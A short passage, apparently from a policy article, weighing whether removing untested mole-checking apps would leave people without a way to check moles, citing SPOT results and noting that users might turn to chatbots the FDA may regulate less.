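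Removing untested apps could also leave some people with no way to check a mole. The SPOT results suggest that this loss would be small for people with a doctor, but it could be larger where dermatologists are scarce. If regulators act only against dedicated apps, some people who lose their app would turn to chatbots, which might be no more accurate and which the FDA may have less power to regulate.
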